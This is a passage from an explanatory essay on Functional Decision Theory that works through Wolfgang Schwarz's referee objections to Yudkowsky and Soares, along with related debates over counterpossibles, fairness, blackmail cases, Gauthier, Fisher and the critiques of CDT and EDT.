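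Yudkowsky and Soares also have a defence against the examples about English, because they treat an agent's hypotheticals as tools for making decisions, like notes on scratch paper, and not as beliefs about other possible worlds. In the MIRI exchange, Soares says that how to set up counterfactuals is "the very point under contention" between CDT and FDT. This defence is fair, since ordinary usage can't show which hypotheticals an agent ought to consult. But it doesn't give them a reason to keep wording that readers will take in the ordinary way.

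In the LessWrong discussion, the user dxu tried to make sense of refusing a blackmailer without relying on odd conditionals. dxu argued that someone who receives a demand might be the real victim or the hypothetical one the blackmailer considers when making his prediction. If she refuses, she is very likely the hypothetical one, and her refusal protects the real one. Another reader in *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)* replied that if the blackmailer creates a conscious simulation, a CDT agent can also have reason to refuse, because her choice might cause him to leave the real victim alone. If he only reads the victim's body language, there is no simulation that she could be. dxu had said that the argument didn't require a simulation, but then it seems to ask a person to doubt that she exists. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was the real version of himself.

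### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

Even with the new wording, the agent's supposition is a counterpossible, and Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted that they lacked a satisfactory account of counterpossibles. Schwarz worried that they said so little about this, because he knew of no good models for supposing impossible propositions.

Mathematicians do make such suppositions when they argue by contradiction. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one, multiply all the primes together, add 1, and derive a contradiction. Schwarz observes that mathematicians accept "if *A* were the case, *B* would be the case" whenever *B* follows from *A*, even if *B* is absurd. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Suppose FDT in fact outputs "one box". By this standard, if it output "both boxes", box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

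If supposition works like that, the formula is useless, because every outcome has probability 1 on the supposition of any output that FDT doesn't give. All such acts get the same meaningless score, the sum of the utilities of every outcome. A version of this problem had already made Soares and Fallenstein's proof-searching algorithm go wrong.

Philosophers' standard account of counterfactuals, developed by Stalnaker and David Lewis, doesn't help either. It says that "if *A* were true, *B* would be true" holds when *B* is true in the possible worlds most like ours where *A* is true. If *A* is true in no possible world, the sentence is called a counterpossible, and Lewis counts it as true whatever *B* is. Timothy Williamson defends this result, while Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, whom Yudkowsky and Soares cite, argue that counterpossibles are not all trivially true. FDT requires Williamson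 to be wrong, but the debate continues, and *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) cites work from both sides. Even a settled logic of counterpossibles might only determine which "if" sentences are true, whereas FDT requires a probability for each outcome.

Schwarz also doubts that an agent's probabilities remain coherent under such a supposition. Coherence requires her to be certain of whatever her other certainties logically entail. While supposing that FDT outputs "both boxes", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because if she starts to wonder whether 0 equals 1, "all bets are off". But basic facts of this kind entail that FDT doesn't output "both boxes". She would have to give that output both probability 1, because she is supposing it, and probability 0, because her other certainties rule it out. Her revised beliefs are then not a probability function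 in the classical sense, and it is unclear what an expected utility calculated from them would mean.

### What else changes under the supposition?

Part of the difficulty is that a supposition about what FDT outputs is very general. It covers everyone who has ever followed FDT in that decision problem. Philosophers understand fairly well how to suppose that a particular event happens at a particular time, but Schwarz knew of no good model for supposing general propositions of this kind, even possible ones.

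He asks what happens to FDT's outputs in other decision problems. Suppose FDT one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and refuses in Blackmail, for related reasons. When an agent supposes that FDT takes both boxes, may she hold fixed that it still refuses blackmailers? If not, the disadvantage of being an easy target for blackmail counts against taking both boxes, even though there is no blackmailer. She could choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different kind of problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say that she should change exactly those things that depend on the output of her decision procedure, but they leave it to the graph G, which they take as given, to specify which things those are.

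Readers of the blog post raised similar questions about what an agent has already observed. One of them, D, proposed a case that Schwarz reconstructed. On Monday, Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday, she asks for $9 back but cannot make him pay. She convinces him that before paying him she had read about FDT and worked out that under FDT he should return the $9, which amused her so much that she paid him $20. Otherwise she would have paid him only $10. Fred probably ends up with $11 if FDT's output is "return the money" and with $10 if it is "keep it". So an FDT agent gives back $9, although he received the $20 days ago.

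D thought that Yudkowsky and Soares never explained how to combine the supposition with known facts. But their formula does specify how to do this in Fred's case. His observations determine which output he supposes to be different, and he doesn't hold the $20 fixed while he compares outputs. That advice may seem absurd, but it isn't vague. The question about other decision problems is harder because the formula provides no answer to it.

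In a later comment, D described an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that carries out the majority's command. If the other two autopilots work, a single one can't change what the aircraft does. If both have failed, the best course is to divert to the nearest airport. D therefore expected a CDT autopilot to divert every time. But D thought an FDT autopilot would crash, because it would suppose that all three had also issued different commands at similar moments in the past, which contradicts its instrument readings. Schwarz didn't see why it would crash, since one can suppose something one knows is false. A version with three human pilots who vote on whether to continue troubled him more. Intuitively they should vote to continue, but CDT seems to imply that each should vote to divert. He called this perplexing and thought it might be a Newcomb-like problem that would be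 fairly easy to set up in reality.

### Could the agent suppose something possible instead?

Schwarz didn't see why the supposition had to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses *A* in this problem". There are possible agents who choose *A*, so this is an ordinary supposition. He guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares had some reason for holding fixed that the agent follows FDT, but said they hadn't given it.

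The preprint partly answers this by considering an agent who asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's forecast is about her actual function. To keep the forecast in line with her act, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts it as if it behaved differently. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that this brings back the original difficulty.

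That reply doesn't fully answer Schwarz's suggestion. The agent could have been a different kind of person, and a predictor who studied her would then probably have made a different forecast. The suggestion works less well for two agents who follow the same procedure but have no common history, like the calculators that humans and aliens built independently. If one had been different, the other would still have been the same. Schwarz's version could therefore recommend one-boxing against an ordinary predictor but not cooperation with a distant duplicate. Yudkowsky and Soares want both, which may be why they insist on the mathematical function.

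### Do CDT agents imagine impossibilities too?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that FDT is no worse off than CDT here. They say that when a causal decision theorist imagines an agent taking one box instead of two, he changes the agent's physical act but not the output of her decision function. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

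Schwarz responded, "Who says that?" When he considers what would happen if someone took one box, he imagines that her decision function outputs one-boxing. He says that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Brian Skyrms don't rely on impossible propositions, and that Pearl's plausibly doesn't either. The calculator example seems to favour him, because a calculator with a faulty circuit could display 3159 and the sum would still be 7336. This is a contradiction only if we also assume that the calculator works properly, and a CDT agent doesn't have to make the equivalent assumption about herself.

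In the MIRI exchange, Soares argues more generally that a deterministic algorithm will do only one thing, but must consider doing others to choose well. Every alternative it considers is inconsistent with a complete enough description of the algorithm and its surroundings. He thinks choice works by making bad outcomes inconsistent in this way. A programmer makes an algorithm go through the possible acts and output the one with the best predicted result, so any worse output would contradict the code.

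Soares applies this to XOR Blackmail, where the homeowner may or may not get a letter and may or may not have termites. Because the predictor is accurate, only two of the four combinations are consistent for any given homeowner. If her algorithm refuses to pay, the letter comes only when there are termites. If it pays, the letter comes only when there are none. She can't control whether she has termites, but her algorithm determines which pair is consistent. Soares says she should reason this way even with the letter in her hand, as if she didn't yet know whether her situation was consistent. "Forcing the contradiction never works," he writes, "but it always would've worked". The predictor has to imagine her in situations that may turn out to be contradictory, and how she would act in them affects what the predictor does.

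This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an impossible supposition is enough to discredit a theory, but Schwarz's complaint was that he didn't know how to calculate with one. Soares himself says the question is which impossibilities an agent should imagine. The description of XOR Blackmail settles this by specifying what the predictor does for each output. Outside such examples, somebody has to work it out. In the same exchange, Soares acknowledges that MIRI had no generic algorithm for logical counterfactuals, although it had one for CDT-type reasoning.

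*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) makes the related argument that if a decision function *f* outputs *b* on input *x* and is optimal, it must somehow deal with the question "What if *f*(*x*) = *c*?", so the best algorithm must consider counterfactuals. But a lookup table that happened to list the best act for every situation would be optimal without considering any. And even if good algorithms do consider counterfactuals, it doesn't follow that FDT's way of evaluating them is right.

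### Attempts to fill the gap

MIRI's researchers had stated the problem at least as forcefully as Schwarz did. In 2015, Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic fail when one supposes a contradiction, and how that affects other logical statements. They weren't sure that these questions were meaningful, or that a satisfactory way of reasoning about "logical counterfactuals" existed. They also saw that ordinary conditional probability wouldn't work, because an output the algorithm doesn't give has probability zero. In March 2017, MIRI said that no model of decision theory was "yet entirely satisfactory".

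The main FDT paper sounds more confident. Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical" and argue that FDT agents may need only a small part of a full theory. An agent has to work out how a predictor's forecast would change if her algorithm had a different output, but she doesn't need to know what would follow from every false mathematical statement. This hope is reasonable, but even that small part raises the question of what stays fixed across different decision problems, and a referee could fairly ask for an answer.

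MIRI's publication list includes a good deal of work on related problems. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, is about assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. This is useful to an agent who doesn't yet know what her decision function outputs, but less so once she has worked out that it outputs "one box" and wants to know what would have happened if it hadn't. The list's entries from 2024 and 2025 are about governing AI, not decision theory.

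A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the referee report suggested another approach. If a perfect predictor blackmails only people who will pay, then someone who has received a demand can't consistently refuse, so she has no real choice. The commenter proposed erasing the information that she has been blackmailed. Two consistent possibilities then remain. Either she would pay and is blackmailed, or she wouldn't pay and isn't. This avoids impossible suppositions, but it needs a rule for how much to erase, and a causal decision theorist will ask why she should ignore something she knows.

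By October 2022, Schwarz had not changed his mind. He told a commenter that FDT was "still only a sketch", whereas CDT and EDT had precise formulations.

### Joyce's representation theorem

Many decision theorists support their theories with general arguments as well as examples. The best known of these arguments are representation theorems. Schwarz would have liked to see one for FDT, and to know which of the preference norms behind CDT Yudkowsky and Soares reject. He regarded both as optional, but Yudkowsky and Soares had claimed that a theorem in Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) also applies to FDT.

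Joyce starts from a person who can rank prospects under different suppositions. For example, she might prefer living by the sea, supposing she takes a new job, to getting a pay rise, supposing she stays. She can also compare how likely things are under different suppositions. If her rankings satisfy Joyce's axioms, one can describe her as maximising expected utility, with probabilities that depend on what she is supposing. Joyce's theorem doesn't specify exactly how her beliefs should change when she supposes something. Joyce concludes that EDT and CDT agree about how to value prospects and differ only about the "epistemic perspective" from which to evaluate acts. Yudkowsky and Soares take FDT to be a third perspective, so they think the theorem covers it too.

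Schwarz replies that FDT violates the first two conditions in Joyce's statement of the theorem. One is that a person's beliefs under a supposition must be coherent, and he had already argued that beliefs under a counterpossible supposition are not. The other is that a person who supposes an act must be certain, under that supposition, that she performs it. This fails in Blackmail with the fallible blackmailer from the preprint. An agent who supposes that FDT outputs "refuse" gives refusing a demand a probability of only 0.0009, instead of the required 1, because she will probably never receive a demand.

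Yudkowsky and Soares could probably repair the Blackmail problem by restating the theorem in terms of outputs instead of acts. An agent who supposes "my procedure outputs 'refuse'" is certain that it does, whether or not anyone blackmails her.

Coherence is harder to restore. In the graph version of FDT, the output of the agent's procedure is a variable, and Pearl's "do" operation gives coherent probabilities for the variables in the graph, but only because the graph leaves out the mathematics that determines the output. If the agent put that mathematics back in, she would again be certain of contradictory things. Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to let her be unsure of some arithmetic. They give her a variable for 6288 + 1048 that "hopefully" has most of its probability on 7336, where a classical probability function would put all of it. A representation theorem for such an agent would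 need weaker assumptions about what she knows of logic and mathematics, and the preprint contains no proof of one.

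## What did the referee say about the paper's case against its rivals?

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for taking one box even when the agent can see that both are full. First, CDT and EDT agents would bind themselves to do so if they had advance notice. Second, an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold, although information shouldn't harm a rational person. Third, agents who take one box end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares say the first two arguments are persuasive because of the third. They write that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, because she will get more of what she wants, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children.

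In his fourth complaint, Schwarz denied that this advantage was an established fact. The paper kept repeating that FDT "outperforms" CDT, but he thought whether this was true depended on how one measures performance.

### What makes a dilemma fair?

No theory can win in every imaginable problem. Yudkowsky and Soares invent an "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to pick the act that comes first alphabetically. A predictor who pays only people who follow this rule will make them rich, but the rule is still silly. They also grant that a mind reader could make FDT agents lose out by giving $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT, or only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

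They therefore limit their claim to "fair" dilemmas, where the agent has no false beliefs about her situation and what she gets "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". (The text Schwarz refereed had "actual and counterfactual behavior".) They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor doesn't care how or why someone takes one box, as long as she does so predictably. In their view, an agent has a say in what she does, even if she has no say in which decision procedure she uses.

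Schwarz asked what "depends on" means here, because each side can read it in a way that favours its own theory. A defender of EDT will say that an outcome depends on an act if the act is evidence for it. Schwarz gives no example, but XOR Blackmail, the case with the termites and the honest predictor, is one. Among people who have the predictor's letter, those who pay have no termites and lose $1,000, while those who refuse have termites and lose $1,000,000. By this measure the EDT agent, who pays, does far better than the FDT agent, who refuses. Yudkowsky and Soares object, correctly, that paying has no effect on the termites, but a defender of EDT doesn't accept that this is the right test.

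A causal decision theorist also asks what would happen if the agent acted differently. But on that view Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. Whatever the box contains, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Only someone who thinks the forecast depends on the agent's decision in the relevant way will both call the problem fair and score it as $990,000 for taking one box against $11,000 for taking both. Schwarz could "vaguely see" a reading of the fairness condition on which FDT agents get more in the long run in many fair problems, though not all. He thought this reading was tailored to FDT and that nobody had an independent standard by which FDT always does better.

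Yudkowsky and Soares use the same kind of argument against CDT. Causal decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better with everything else held constant. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that each theory holds different things constant and so has its own notion of dominance, which makes dominance useless as a neutral criterion. They prefer to compare how much utility agents get. But that requires deciding which agents to compare and in which situations, and the theories differ on this too.

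They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. In a footnote, they imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent might win. It seems fairer to compare the FDT agent with a CDT agent who must act differently from a copy of himself, but they don't know a general method for converting problems in this way. They can say only that they have failed to construct an "intuitively fair" dilemma in which FDT loses.

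### Which agents should we compare?

When explaining in his post why he disagrees with FDT, Schwarz describes two ways to compare how well agents do. The first is to compare agents who face the same choice. If both see a million dollars in the transparent box, the CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent with $1,000,000. The second accounts for different agents facing different choices, since blackmailers tend to avoid people known to follow FDT. We then ask which rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime.

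Schwarz thinks the engineer's question makes sense. In January 2019 he told a reader that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thought a somewhat better test of a theory was how well it does across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. On that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better. He added that he couldn't prove his test was the right one.

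He also thinks the engineer's answer depends on the environment. In a later post, *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, he describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A transparent box contains $1,000, and the agent can take either an opaque box or both boxes. A demon has predicted what she would do in the original Newcomb's problem, and has put a million dollars in the opaque box if she would take both boxes there and nothing if she would take one. Everyone should take both boxes here, which gives $1,000 to someone who would one-box in the original problem and $1,001,000 to someone who would two-box. Schwarz finds the two problems equally far-fetched, and he sees no reason to call only one of them unfair.

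Yudkowsky and Soares's condition does distinguish the two problems. In Newcomb's Revenge, the money depends on what the agent would do in a different problem, and they explicitly set such cases aside. A causal decision theorist can reply that this makes no difference, because her present choice doesn't affect the opaque box in either problem.

One reader of the post made the more practical objection that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people often decide whether to trust each other by judging character, whereas vengeful demons are rare. If that is right, the engineer has a reason to prefer one-boxers. Schwarz replied that such situations may resemble Newcomb's problem only if people care about nothing but money, pleasure or years in prison, and that real people also care about each other, their integrity and their reputation.

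Schwarz had already suggested building agents who care about such things. In his version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners get one year if they stay silent and five if they confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Suppose a prisoner cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own, so she wants to minimise the total. If the twin stays silent, her own silence makes the total two years and her confession makes it ten. If the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. So a CDT agent stays silent. Similarly, a CDT agent with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz credits this approach to the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn.

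A reader named James objected in October 2022 that this confuses goals with strategies and leaves no standard for judging decision theories. Schwarz's point indeed doesn't settle what a selfish prisoner should do. But he was discussing whether evolution should have favoured FDT's choices, so it matters that CDT agents who care about others can do well too.

### Paying a blackmailer one dollar

In Schwarz's most striking example, someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public. She can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing has no value as a deterrent. The blackmailer predicts her reaction extremely reliably but not infallibly, so even an FDT agent might receive the demand. Schwarz says that she should obviously pay and that FDT's advice to refuse is "insane".

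James replied that FDT doesn't always advise refusal. If some blackmailers make threats regardless of how the victim will react, an FDT agent pays when the demand is small enough. How small it must be depends on exactly how the blackmailers are described.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that exposure costs the victim $100,000. A fraction *q* of blackmailers threaten her whatever they predict, and the rest always predict her response correctly and threaten her only if she will pay. If her policy is to pay a demand of *D* dollars, she always receives the demand and loses *D*. If her policy is to refuse, she receives it with probability *q* and loses *q* × $100,000 on average. Refusing is therefore better only when *D* is greater than *q* × $100,000.

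| Blackmailers who threaten regardless (*q*) | An FDT agent pays any demand below |
|---|---|
| 10% | $10,000 |
| 1% | $1,000 |
| 0.1% | $100 |
| 0.001% | $1 |

In this illustration, an FDT agent refuses to pay $1 only if fewer than one blackmailer in 100,000 makes threats even to people who won't pay. If exposure cost $1,000,000, the proportion would have to be below one in a million. So James was right that FDT handles small demands more sensibly than the example suggests, and the greater the threatened loss, the more reliable the blackmailer must be for Schwarz's example to work.

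Schwarz conceded that FDT might recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer was. He asked whether James denied that a blackmailer could be so reliable that FDT would advise against paying $1. The table shows that this is possible. When James quoted the post, it described the blackmailer only as "not infallible". It now adds "but extremely reliable", which the example needs.

Schwarz's underlying objection doesn't require such a small demand. At *q* = 1%, an FDT agent refuses to pay $2,000. That policy costs her $1,000 on average, compared with $2,000 for a policy of paying. But if she receives the demand, she loses $100,000 when she could have lost $2,000. Whether she has made a mistake depends on whether we judge her policy or the choice she then faces, and Schwarz says neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

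James also proposed treating thought experiments like the unit tests that programmers run on their code. People would write both the theory and the problem as programs, and the theory would pass if its strategy got the highest possible score. This would at least force people to specify their examples fully. For instance, if the selective blackmailers overlook a tenth of the people who would pay, the threshold at *q* = 1% rises from $1,000 to about $1,110. James claimed that only FDT passes all the tests. Schwarz answered that someone must first decide what counts as passing, and that in his view FDT fails every test in his post.

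### Procreation

Schwarz thinks FDT gives even stranger advice because the agent's supposition covers everyone who follows the theory, not just herself. In his case Procreation, an agent is deciding whether to have a child, which she knows would make her miserable. She has reason to believe her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, there is a significant chance she wouldn't exist, and she would much rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having a child. A CDT agent takes her own existence for granted, stays childless and has a much better life.

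FDT's recommendation depends on the values and probabilities involved. Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 90 and non-existence 0. Let *c* be the probability that she wouldn't exist if FDT advised against having children. Staying childless is then worth (1 − *c*) × 100 and having a child is worth 90, so FDT recommends having one only if *c* is more than 10%.

In January 2019, a reader argued that the case was inconsistent if the father was certain to have made the same decision as his child. The father would have had a child only because his own existence depended on a similar decision by his own father, and so on back through the generations. The chain would have to begin with someone who had no such reason to procreate and therefore stayed childless. Schwarz replied that he hadn't meant the decisions to be certain to match, and that in his version he saw no statistical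 sense in which FDT agents do better than CDT agents.

James later objected that a father who faced this choice would have stayed childless, because his existence didn't depend on the choice in the way his daughter's does. Schwarz pointed out that the agent only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. This removes the contradiction, because a reasonable belief can be false. But the more she doubts that her father was in her position, the lower *c* is, and if *c* falls below 10% in the illustration, FDT gives the same advice as CDT.

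Another reader complained in January 2022 that the comparison was unfair because a CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and no life. One could make the cases match by giving each agent a father who followed her theory. A CDT father would have stayed childless, so the CDT agent probably wouldn't exist. Yudkowsky and Soares wanted this sort of conversion for the agent with a copy. However, in Schwarz's original case the two agents have the same kind of father, the same evidence and the same options. Their problems differ only if the father's choice depends on the FDT agent's decision in a way that matters, which a causal decision theorist denies. Although the example doesn't refute FDT, it shows that one can't establish that FDT agents do better without first settling what makes a comparison fair.

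### Gauthier and Fisher

Schwarz's fifth complaint was that the paper didn't mention two theories closely resembling FDT. One is in David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), and the other is Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory". Cases like Blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma motivated both.

Gauthier thought that the rule of always maximising one's own utility defeats itself. As the philosopher Darwall explains the argument, people in a prisoner's dilemma would often gain from agreeing to cooperate, but they may be able to make such an agreement only if they are the kind of people who will keep it. Gauthier therefore recommended "constrained maximisation", which requires keeping mutually beneficial agreements. MacIntosh, in *Two Gauthiers?*, divides the argument into two steps. First, it is rational to acquire a disposition to behave morally towards people who share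 it, because this gives one the highest utility one can practically get in dealing with them. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

A case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit shows how close this is to FDT. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and offers her a lift if she will pay $1,000 when they reach the city. The driver can't enforce payment but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. CDT and EDT agents see no point in paying once they are safe, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves them there. A constrained maximiser and an FDT agent both keep the agreement.

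But their reasons differ. Gauthier's agent benefits from having acquired a disposition that other people can partly detect. An FDT agent works out at the moment of choice which output of her decision function is best, so she doesn't need to have acquired a disposition beforehand. She can also cooperate without an agreement, even with a distant duplicate she has never spoken to. But she has no direct reason to keep her word to someone whose behaviour doesn't depend on her decision function.

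Parfit (2001) attacked Gauthier's second step. In his early statements of the view, Gauthier had assumed that if we acquire a disposition because we reasonably believe it will make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. Parfit pointed out that if others can tell when we are faking, it could also be in our interests to be truly disposed to carry out our own threats and ignore other people's. On Gauthier's assumption, it would then be rational to ignore a threat even when the result is disastrous. This is essentially Schwarz's objection about Blackmail, so philosophers were already arguing about FDT's most controversial advice before Yudkowsky and Soares wrote their paper.

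Schwarz has some sympathy for the idea that ideally rational agents could bind themselves in advance. Such an agent would take one box if she had known about Newcomb's problem before the prediction. But he says she would then be blindly carrying out an earlier plan, not deciding to one-box. FDT instead treats one-boxing itself as a rational decision.

Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* identifies problems in Gauthier's formulation and develops a new one. The new formulation judges a choice by evaluating the disposition behind it at a "critical point", the last time before the choice when there would have been a natural opportunity to shape the agent's dispositions. In Newcomb's problem, this point comes before the predictor fills the boxes, so the best disposition is to take one box. Fisher thinks intuitions about cases give no strong reason to prefer either his theory or CDT. He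 argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people commonly use a notion of rationality. That at least gives a reason for preferring one standard of success to another, and Schwarz thought the FDT paper lacked such a reason.

FDT and Fisher's theory seem to differ when the predictor relies on observations from before the agent was born. In that case there was no chance to shape her dispositions in time, so Fisher's theory appears to recommend taking both boxes, unless one moves the critical point to before her birth. FDT recommends taking one box however early the predictor made the forecast, provided the forecast depends on her decision function. Yudkowsky knew about this difference. When a forum user mentioned Fisher's paper during the discussions of TDT, Yudkowsky replied that Fisher was heading towards TDT but hadn't quite got there. He also objected that Fisher's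 theory needs another decision theory to choose the best disposition. He could have answered much of the referee's complaint by including that reply in the paper.

The May 2018 preprint does list Gauthier among those with similar ideas, but it cites a 1994 article rather than *Morals by Agreement*, and it doesn't cite Fisher. It calls the listed writers' ideas "reminiscent of FDT" without explaining how they differ from FDT. Levinstein and Soares likewise credit Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier with related ideas. Schwarz wanted to know what was new, and a specialist can't learn that from a list of names.

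### What the paper says about EDT and CDT

Schwarz's sixth complaint was that the paper's criticisms of CDT and EDT were very long and "largely unoriginal, superficial, or mistaken". He thought one mistake was the claim that an EDT agent who is certain she will do something must do it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's example, an agent who is certain she will take $1 instead of $100 can't imagine taking the $100, so she takes the $1.

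The probability of an outcome *o* given an act *B* is usually defined as P(*o* and *B*) / P(*B*). If an agent is certain that she won't do *B*, this is 0/0. Schwarz guessed that Yudkowsky and Soares were assuming that the expected utility of *B* is then undefined, and that any defined expected utility is better than an undefined one. He said that many people, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, had argued against the first assumption. For example, a point chosen at random on the Earth's surface has zero probability of being exactly on the equator, but if it is on the equator, it still seems to have a 50% chance of being in the western hemisphere. He didn't see why anyone would find the second assumption plausible.

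Yudkowsky and Soares have a better example, which doesn't require certainty. An agent can take $1 or $100, and there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she almost always takes the $1, taking the $100 is evidence that a ray has hit her and that she will lose $900 overall, so an EDT agent takes the $1. But if she starts out expecting to take the $100, the same reasoning leads her to take it. The example therefore shows only that EDT can keep an agent in a bad habit.

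Schwarz also objected to using medical cases such as the smoking lesion. He said that Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who defend EDT, had convincingly argued that EDT would go wrong only in highly unusual versions of these cases. A standard defence of EDT is that the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices her craving already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that this "tickle defence" works on an adequate account of how rational people deliberate, although others had used models of deliberation to argue against it. But if the defence works in general, EDT agrees with CDT and recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

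Yudkowsky and Soares concede much of this in the May 2018 preprint. They call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it, pointing out that if everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, and there would be no correlation between smoking and the lesion. They rely instead on XOR Blackmail, where an EDT agent pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. That makes their case against EDT stronger than Schwarz's summary suggests, although he suspected that Ahmed would not accept any example as a failure of EDT.

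Yudkowsky and Soares argue against CDT with a case of Ahmed's called Dicing with Death. Death has predicted whether you will be in Aleppo or Damascus and is waiting for you there. For a small fee, you can let a coin decide, and Death can't predict the coin. Using the coin would cut your chance of dying from almost 1 to 1/2. But a CDT agent who is undecided already thinks she has a 50% chance of surviving in either city, so she won't pay for the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "wildly irrational".

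In his reply, a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz says the argument overlooks how beliefs change during deliberation. The more the agent leans towards Damascus, the more she expects Death there, and the better Aleppo looks. If she remains undecided, something has to break the tie. If Death can't predict how the tie will be broken, she has a 50% chance of survival without paying the fee. If Death can predict it, Schwarz thinks CDT endorses none of her options, including the coin, because once she is sure she will toss it, she could go straight to Aleppo and save the fee. He finds this "a little awkward" but reasonable, and he makes the fee larger to show why. If tossing the coin meant losing her arms, and she was sure she would toss it, going straight to Aleppo would look clearly better. He also says deciding to toss the coin is the best of the unstable options, so his version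 of CDT comes closer to Ahmed's verdict than the original argument suggests. He had a narrower complaint about the paper, which was that Yudkowsky and Soares treated CDT's failure in such cases as agreed, when most causal decision theorists would deny it.

He also complained that they ignored almost all of the detailed versions of CDT and used only Judea Pearl's, which he found comparatively sketchy. They regard Pearl's as perhaps the most complete. *Confession of a causal decision theorist* describes another family of versions, in which the agent first lists hypotheses *K* about how outcomes depend causally on her options. On the supposition that she does *A*, the probability of an outcome *o* is

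P_A(o) = Σ_K P(K) · P(o | A and K)

In Newcomb's problem, the hypotheses are that box B is full and that it is empty. The formula gives each the same probability whichever act she considers, so taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, just as in Pearl's version. Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they use Pearl's graphs only to represent which things are independent of the agent's act, and that any version of CDT that treats the same things as independent will give the same results. That answer is sufficient for Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't defend their claim that CDT agents imagine impossibilities, which Schwarz denied for several other versions of CDT. The graphs also don't settle what an undecided agent should do in Dicing with Death, although the preprint discusses proposals by James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius on that question.

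### Reasons to reject and reasons to disagree

Schwarz gives his verdicts on Blackmail and Procreation as reasons to think FDT is false, not as reasons to reject the paper. The six numbered complaints come from his referee report. A revision could have addressed parts of them, but several also raise questions about the theory that better writing wouldn't settle.

| Complaint | What a revision needed to do | What would remain in dispute |
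|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts or outputs | Use one formulation throughout | Whether agents should evaluate outputs instead of acts |
| 2. Impossible suppositions | Say more about how they work | Whether anyone can make sense of them |
| 3. Joyce's theorem | Prove the claim or drop it | Little, since Schwarz considered a theorem optional |
| 4. FDT "outperforms" its rivals | Define fairness or claim less | Whether to judge policies or single choices |
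| 5. Fisher and Gauthier | Explain how FDT differs | Nothing about whether FDT is true |
| 6. Errors about CDT and EDT | Correct them and answer the published defences | Whether either theory ever gives bad advice |

Most of the middle column requires only rewriting, which supports Schwarz's view that a few more rounds of major revision could probably have made the paper publishable. Impossible suppositions and fairness are harder, because Yudkowsky and Soares didn't have the theory they needed for either. They could still have made the more modest claim, which Schwarz already accepted, that selfish FDT agents often do better on average in problems like Blackmail and the twin prisoner's dilemma.

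## What does "Cheating Death in Damascus" argue?

Philosophers have disagreed about Newcomb's problem for decades, so Levinstein and Soares consider it a poor test for a new theory. They look instead for cases where they expect nearly everyone, whatever their theory, to agree about what to do. They argue that CDT gets some of these cases wrong and that EDT gets another wrong. If these clearer cases make FDT the accepted theory, they say, one-boxing should become the accepted answer to Newcomb's problem.

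### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the story behind the title famous among decision theorists in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo. Death is waiting for him there, because he had expected to find the man in Aleppo.

In Levinstein and Soares's version, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. He predicted yesterday whether you would stay or flee to Aleppo. His predictions are never wrong, and he can't change this one now. You value your life at $1,000 and fleeing costs $1. If you and Death are in the same city tomorrow, you die.

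| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| You stay | $0 | $1,000 |
| You flee | $999 | −$1 |

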